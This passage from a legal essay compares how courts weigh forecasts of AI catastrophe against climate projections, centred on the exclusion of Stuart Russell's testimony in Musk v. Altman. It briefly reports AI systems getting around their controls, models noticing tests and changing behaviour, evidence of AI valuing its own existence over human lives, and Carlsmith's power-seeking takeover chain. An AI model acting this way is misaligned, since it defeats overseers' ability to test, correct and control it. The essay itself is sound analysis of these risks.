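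His testimony was limited even on the permitted subjects. TechYes' *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), a live account of the testimony, reports that OpenAI's lawyer objected to his remarks on job losses as speculative, and the judge asked Musk's side to move on. She also struck a comment about Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. Musk's lawyers had allotted 30 minutes to questioning the expert.

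### Hansen in 2007 and Russell in 2026

Judge Sessions admitted Hansen's forecast of collapsing ice sheets even though it had no error rate. But Hansen had reached his conclusions himself, and the carmakers could question him about every step. OpenAI's lawyers could also question Russell about the extinction estimates, but he could only say that he did not know how other people had reached them.

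Russell's opinion was much more cautious than Hansen's. Hansen called a large rise in sea level virtually certain if emissions kept growing, while Russell wrote only that unaddressed risks "could" become catastrophic. If we consider only how much each expert claimed, the Oakland judge excluded an opinion that was easier to defend than the one the Vermont judge admitted.

The setting explains part of the difference. Vermont was defending a regulation, so the size of the danger was a natural subject. Sessions also heard the case without a jury. In Oakland the question was whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their duties to a charity. Breaking a promise to put safety before profit would be a breach whether the chance of extinction was 20 percent or one in a million.

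Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported that, shortly before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers limited the jurors to an advisory role, so the final decision was hers. That weakened the argument for shielding them from frightening testimony, although frightened jurors can still give a judge bad advice.

### A report that could have passed

To get a probability past the March objection, Russell would have had to adopt one and show how he calculated it. He would have needed to define a catastrophe, set a date, and state how much safety work he assumed, much as a climate projection assumes a path of emissions. Then he could have broken the forecast into steps. Suppose he had estimated a 30 percent chance that a company builds an AI system able to escape human control within ten years, a 20 percent chance that such a system escapes, and a 10 percent chance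 that an escape kills nearly everyone. Multiplying these gives 0.6 percent.

Russell would have needed evidence for every figure, since OpenAI could have attacked each one. Tests of how often existing systems get around their controls offer some evidence about the chance of an escape, but he would have had little except judgment to estimate the chance that an escape kills nearly everyone. A judge might still have excluded the result. Russell could also have cited a published survey, but he would have had to show how the researchers chose the experts and whether such experts forecast well.

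Russell had an argument that could work even with a very rough estimate of the risk. He said in his deposition that people would reasonably accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year. A 0.6 percent risk over ten years is about 60,000 times as high. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too large, the risk would still be 60 times his limit. A regulator could find this persuasive, but it would be less useful to a jury in a charity case. The limit is also a judgment about values, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. And the estimate still needs some basis, because a pure guess could be wrong by any factor.

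The simplest fix would have been to leave out the probabilities. In his deposition, Russell mentioned evidence that AI systems value their own existence above human lives. He could have described the tests behind it, explained how severe harm might follow, and let OpenAI's lawyers ask how realistic the tests were. That would have answered the hearsay objection, but the judge would probably still have excluded the subject in April.

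### Was the ruling too strict?

Gonzalez Rogers's written reasons for excluding the opinion concern the extinction probabilities. She could have struck the numbers and kept the opinion, which is roughly how Molo read the order. She had also accepted Russell's experience as part of the basis for his opinion on companies' incentives. How badly a computer system might fail is closer to his expertise than what motivates investors.

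OpenAI was badly placed to call Russell's views alarmist. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that has clashed with OpenAI, pointed out that Altman and Russell both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Musk did not need an expert to bring up what Altman had said, because a party's own words are not hearsay when an opponent uses them against him. Since Musk's claim was about a broken promise, what the founders believed mattered more than whether they were right.

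OpenAI's point about frightened jurors deserves some weight. Jurors in a murder trial hear about violent death, but they are not told that they may be the next victims. Jurors who think a company might kill their children could punish it for building AI at all, regardless of how it treated a charity. But most of that risk of prejudice comes from figures such as 1 to 3 percent a year, and a warning from the judge might have addressed the rest.

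The judge was right to exclude the probabilities. Her ban on any mention of catastrophe is hard to justify on grounds of reliability, but it was a reasonable way to keep a three-week trial on its subject. Jurors still heard why careless development could be dangerous from the opinions she admitted.

### A verdict about the calendar

Russell's evidence did not affect the result. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form, so they did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity.

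Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and complained in a post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". Reports of the planned appeal do not mention the ruling on Russell. The appeal judges would have little reason to consider that ruling unless they first revived Musk's claims, because testimony about extinction could not have shown when he learned of OpenAI's change of course.

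## What the rulings turned on, and how AI catastrophe forecasts compare

The Oakland jury decided Musk's suit on a question of timing, and most of the climate cases were also resolved on grounds other than the forecast. The table leaves out the American damages suits because no judge has yet ruled on a projection in any of them.

| Case | Forecast | Who made it | Contested? | Legal test | Result |
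|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Massachusetts v. EPA*, 2007 | Sea 20 to 70 cm higher by 2100 | Massachusetts's declarants | No | Standing | Accepted, 5–4 |
| *Green Mountain*, 2007 | Metres of sea level rise | James Hansen | Yes, at trial | Rule 702 and *Daubert* | Admitted, but not needed for the result |
| *Coalition for Responsible Regulation*, 2012 | Greenhouse gases endanger the public | EPA, from official assessments | Yes | Arbitrary and capricious review | Upheld |
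| Polar bear, 2013 | Two thirds of bears gone by mid-century | Government scientists | Yes | The same | Upheld |
| Bearded seal, 2016 | Endangered by 2095 | Federal agency | Yes | The same | Upheld |
| *Urgenda*, 2019 | Dangerous warming without deep cuts by 2020 | IPCC | No | Human rights | Cuts ordered |
| *Juliana*, 2020 | Sea 15 to 30 ft higher by 2100 | Plaintiffs' experts | Barely | Standing | Dismissed for lack of a remedy |
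| Pacific walrus, 2021 | Nothing reliable after 2060 | Federal agency | Yes | Arbitrary and capricious review | Rejected |
| *Sharma*, 2022 | A million children in hospital with heat stress | Plaintiffs' experts | No | Duty of care | No duty |
| *Held*, 2023–24 | Montana up to 9.8°F warmer by 2100 | Plaintiffs' experts | Barely | Proof at trial | Findings of fact, and the law struck down |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen*, 2024 | Deadlier heatwaves | IPCC | No | Human rights | Association won, individuals lost |
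| *Lliuya*, 2025 | 1% chance of a flood in 30 years | Court's experts | Yes | Threat to property | Dismissed as too unlikely |
| *Lighthiser*, 2025–26 | 205 million extra tonnes a year by 2027 | Jesse Jenkins | By argument only | Standing | Dismissed |
| *Hunt*, 2025 | Lost jobs and other harms, no probability | Plaintiff, citing experts | No, taken as true | Standing | Dismissed |
| *Musk v. Altman*, 2026 | Risks "could become potentially catastrophic" | Stuart Russell | Yes | Rules 702 and 403 | Excluded |
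| Kaufmyn's trial, 2026 | Possible extinction in one to three years | Defendant | Unclear | Necessity | Convicted |

Lliuya is the only climate plaintiff in the table who lost because the predicted danger was too unlikely. The appeal judges in *Lighthiser* also rejected a forecast, but it was about what federal officials would do. The courts in *Hunt* and *Musk* did not test a worked-out forecast of AI catastrophe, because Hunt gave no probability and Russell did not adopt the probabilities he cited.

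### What the accepted forecasts had in common

Judges believed a forecast most readily when the harm had already begun. Massachusetts was losing land, and Montana's children were breathing smoke. The bearded seal was an exception, because the agency protected it while its population was still large, based on the sea ice it was expected to lose. Existing harm did not guarantee a win, since *Juliana* failed even though Levi Draheim's family had fled floods several times.

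Established physics gave judges a reason to trust projections that went beyond past experience. But Judge Sessions admitted Hansen's forecast even though Hansen had no model of a collapsing ice sheet. In *Lliuya*, the physics of the wave mattered less than how often the ice would fall, which the court's experts estimated from five events.

Hindcasts mattered less than a scientist might expect. The experts in *Lliuya* ran them, but Judge Seeley accepted the models in *Held* after a single sentence on their reliability. No court in the table rejected a climate projection for lacking a hindcast. A record of past accuracy is most useful when an opponent attacks the forecast, and in half of the climate cases nobody seriously challenged the projections.

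An official assessment that the opponent had already accepted was stronger evidence. The Dutch and Swiss governments had accepted such assessments, so they had little room to dispute the danger. Hansen is an exception here too, because his forecast went far beyond the IPCC's. *Sharma* is an exception in the other direction, because the Australian minister accepted the science and still won.

Victories were most reliable under statutes that require officials to make predictions, where judges had to decide only whether the agency had reasoned sensibly. The walrus decision failed because the agency had reversed itself without properly explaining why. A law covering future harm is not always enough, as Lliuya found under the German Civil Code, which leaves the judge to decide how likely a threat must be.

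American federal courts also required plaintiffs to show a loss of their own. Other courts were less strict. A Dutch foundation sued on behalf of residents in general, and Montana's constitution gives its environmental right to everyone. In the Swiss case, the association won, while four of its members who described their own suffering lost.

Sixteen prominent cases cannot show which feature mattered most, especially because several of the features tend to occur together. A state losing land, for example, has both a visible harm and a loss particular to it.

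### How people forecast an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe forecast usually combines a claim about how capable AI will become with a claim about the harm that will follow, and the evidence for the first claim is much better.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in capability. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and work out each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

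Outsiders have examined the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, published in 2026 under the pseudonym ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An expert witness could therefore defend the doubling time more confidently than any single horizon.

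The trend mostly covers work that a computer can grade. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. None of these measures estimates how much harm a capable system would do.

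In surveys, researchers estimate the chance of AI catastrophe directly. Bliss writes in *Existential Advocacy*, a study of lawyers who work on threats to humanity's survival, that around half of AI experts see at least a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. The claim in the news article he cites is looser, with the median respondent giving a 5 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, from human-level AI. A cross-examiner would ask which question the researchers had answered. Bliss also notes that specialists' estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the next century at one in six, and William MacAskill, whose estimate is probably below 1 percent.

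Some forecasters write dated scenarios. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how automated AI research could produce superintelligence within about three years. The group has revised its dates several times since. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

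*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR had measured in one study, the date would be spring 2029. If they were four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, it would be autumn 2027.

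Three months later the group revised its view again, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive August model had given this much AI-driven acceleration less than a 4 percent chance by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, which would expose them to difficult questions in cross-examination.

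Incidents and safety tests show how current systems behave. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This weakens reassuring test results in particular, because a model may have behaved well only because it noticed the test.

### Carlsmith's six steps

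In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He tried to connect capability to catastrophe through a series of steps, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
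| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent, in a note that gave no new figures for the steps. He had never claimed much precision. His low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent partly with his mood. He also warned that the people he discussed AI with most were heavily selected for being worried about it.

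Carlsmith's chain, like the one in *Clapper*, depends on other people's choices, because companies must choose to release dangerous systems and governments must fail to stop them. Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) describes how the federal government's suit against Hawaii failed partly because it relied on a similar chain.

But "chain of possibilities" is a poor description of an argument that assigns a probability to every step. If those probabilities are sound, multiplying them gives the chance that all the steps happen. Using many steps can even make a danger look too small. If an analyst splits one step into five and cautiously gives each no more than 90 percent, the combined estimate cannot exceed 59 percent, even if the original step is certain. Carlsmith discusses this bias and notes that his total leaves out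 other routes to the same disaster.

The stronger objection to Carlsmith's numbers is that they rest only on his judgment. Better capability forecasts would only partly answer it. If METR's trend made his first two steps certain, his original total would rise from 5 to about 10 percent, and the remaining steps would still depend on how such systems behave and how people respond. Someone who learned that the first two steps had happened might reasonably change the later figures too, but a judge would want to know what evidence supported the changes.

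Carlsmith's forecasts can be roughly compared with the risk the German court assessed in *Lliuya*, which covered 30 years. If the AI risk were spread evenly over the years to 2070, his 5 percent would come to about 3 percent over 30 years, and his later figure to more than 6 percent. Lliuya would have lost at anything below 5 percent, but German courts accept a lower probability when more is at stake, and an AI catastrophe would threaten human civilization rather than one house in Huaraz. An American court applying "certainly impending" would probably find either figure too low, and one applying "substantial risk" would have to decide whether 6 percent is substantial.

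### Stronger and weaker than they look

| What a court may ask | Climate projection | AI catastrophe forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Why trust it beyond past experience? | Known physics, weaker for ice sheets | Trends and judgment |
| How well did old forecasts do? | 14 of 17 global temperature projections were accurate | Good evidence on capability, none on catastrophe |
| What does it assume? | A stated emissions path | Often nothing stated |
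| Where does the range come from? | Many models and runs, adjusted by experts | Disagreement between forecasters |
| Has harm begun? | Yes, in many places | Incidents on a far smaller scale |
| Can an opponent check the work? | Usually | Often not, when the data belongs to a company |

AI forecasters can often check their predictions within a year, which critics who call AI forecasts untestable overlook. Witnesses who testify about sea level in 2100 will not live to see whether the projections were right. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March she thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The uncertainty on that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.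 METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

*AI 2027* also contains predictions that people can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. They were grading their own predictions, but an opposing expert could repeat the exercise because they published the predictions in advance. An error of a year or so in the date of an event matters much less to a regulator than an error about whether it will happen.

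The scenario forecasters have also adopted a useful practice from climate science. Since August 2026, their dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, which makes them close to projections. But they offer only one such path, while the IPCC used five.

Developers' own statements, such as the extinction warning Sam Altman signed, are stronger evidence than critics admit. They would help a plaintiff show that a company knew of a danger, as Exxon's old projections may help the cities, but they would not help show how large the danger is.

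The documented incidents are also limited evidence for either side. They show that AI systems sometimes get around their controls, which supports part of Carlsmith's fourth step. But he set the threshold for that step at a trillion dollars of damage, far more than any recorded incident has caused, and nobody has a tested method for extrapolating from these incidents to damage on that scale. Climate scientists have the same problem with ice sheets, because they can't infer from a small observed loss how fast a sheet would collapse.

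Secrecy is a further weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. A court can order a company to disclose such evidence to the other side under a protective order, but members of the public and experts who are not involved in a lawsuit cannot check it. The EPA drew a similar complaint when it published its futility calculation without the model files.

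### An assessment without government approval

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC report. Countries commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

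The experts had full discretion over the AI report's content. That protects them from the complaint that politicians wrote the science, but it also means the report lacks the government approval that made the IPCC so effective in court. A government that nominated a panel member can still say it never agreed to a particular sentence.

The report is also less definite. It does not recommend specific policies, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, it says that a slowdown, continued progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration are all plausible up to 2030. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may choose measures that don't work, while those who wait for firm evidence may act too late. This is a sensible account of the problem for a minister, but it gives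 little help to a plaintiff who has to show that a harm is likely, and a defendant would cite the word "plausible" against her.

An American litigant would still do better with this report than with the borrowed percentages in Russell's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in the order that restricted Russell, also excluded press releases about two state attorneys general's decisions on OpenAI, partly because nobody from their offices would testify. An expert who had worked on the safety report could explain the reasoning behind its conclusions and answer questions about them. The report gives such an expert a peer-reviewed summary of where researchers agree, and it may carry more weight before an agency than in court, because agencies do not have to follow the rules of evidence.

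### Catastrophic risk as a legal term

State legislatures have started to define catastrophic AI risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

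This definition makes forecasting easier because a forecaster can look at past industrial accidents and cyberattacks of that size, whereas human extinction has no past cases. The threshold is a thousandth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth step. But the "single incident" requirement leaves out a gradual loss of human control, the outcome he feared most, and the statute sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material.

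Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Because developers write these forecasts themselves, under a legal duty, they could hardly dismiss one as an outsider's speculation if it were used in court.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could supply a forecast whose author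 examined the evidence and can explain it, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers found missing.

None of this provides the right to challenge a rejected petition, which helped Massachusetts in 2007. SB 53 places duties on developers and leaves its penalties to the state's Attorney General. A resident cannot petition an agency to find a model dangerous and then sue if it refuses. New York's law relies on officials to enforce it too. The Illinois law also places duties on developers, according to published summaries.

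A state could create such a right, but it would be most useful in the state's own courts. The procedural right in *Massachusetts* came from Congress, and a plaintiff relying on a state-created right in federal court would still need a concrete injury, as Massachusetts had with its loss of land. For now, the laws help forecasts mainly by producing evidence. They may also help a plaintiff who has already suffered harm argue that the developer should have foreseen it, because the laws will have required the developer to assess that risk.

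### How the comparison misleads

People who worry about AI can object that climate science sets the wrong standard. Judges could look at decades of rising seas and shrinking glaciers, while an AI system that escaped control might give little warning. Nobody can have a record of correctly forecasting extinctions, but engineers estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown without waiting for many meltdowns, and in *Baltimore Gas* the Supreme Court accepted an assumption about a nuclear waste store that nobody had built. The remedy may also be simpler for AI. *Juliana* failed because the plaintiffs' remedy required a new national energy system, whereas a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and a judge could tell whether one of them had obeyed an order to stop.

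This is a good argument for letting an agency act on imperfect forecasts. It is less persuasive in court, because reactor engineers have failure records for valves and pumps, and Carlsmith had no comparable records for his third, fourth and fifth steps. A simple order may also be ineffective if developers abroad carry on.

Sceptics can object that the comparison is too generous to AI forecasts because it implies that they will improve as data accumulates, as climate science did. More measurements of task length will not produce a law that connects task length to harm. The forecasters' models can be badly wrong even on short-range questions, as the AI Futures Project's were in 2026.

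Climate and AI forecasts also treat human choices differently. Emissions depend on what people decide, but a climate modeller can take them as an input without changing the physics. In Carlsmith's estimate, nearly every step depends on what companies and governments decide, and they may decide differently after reading the forecast. If a warning leads a company to add safeguards and no disaster follows, nobody can easily tell whether the forecast was wrong or helped prevent one.
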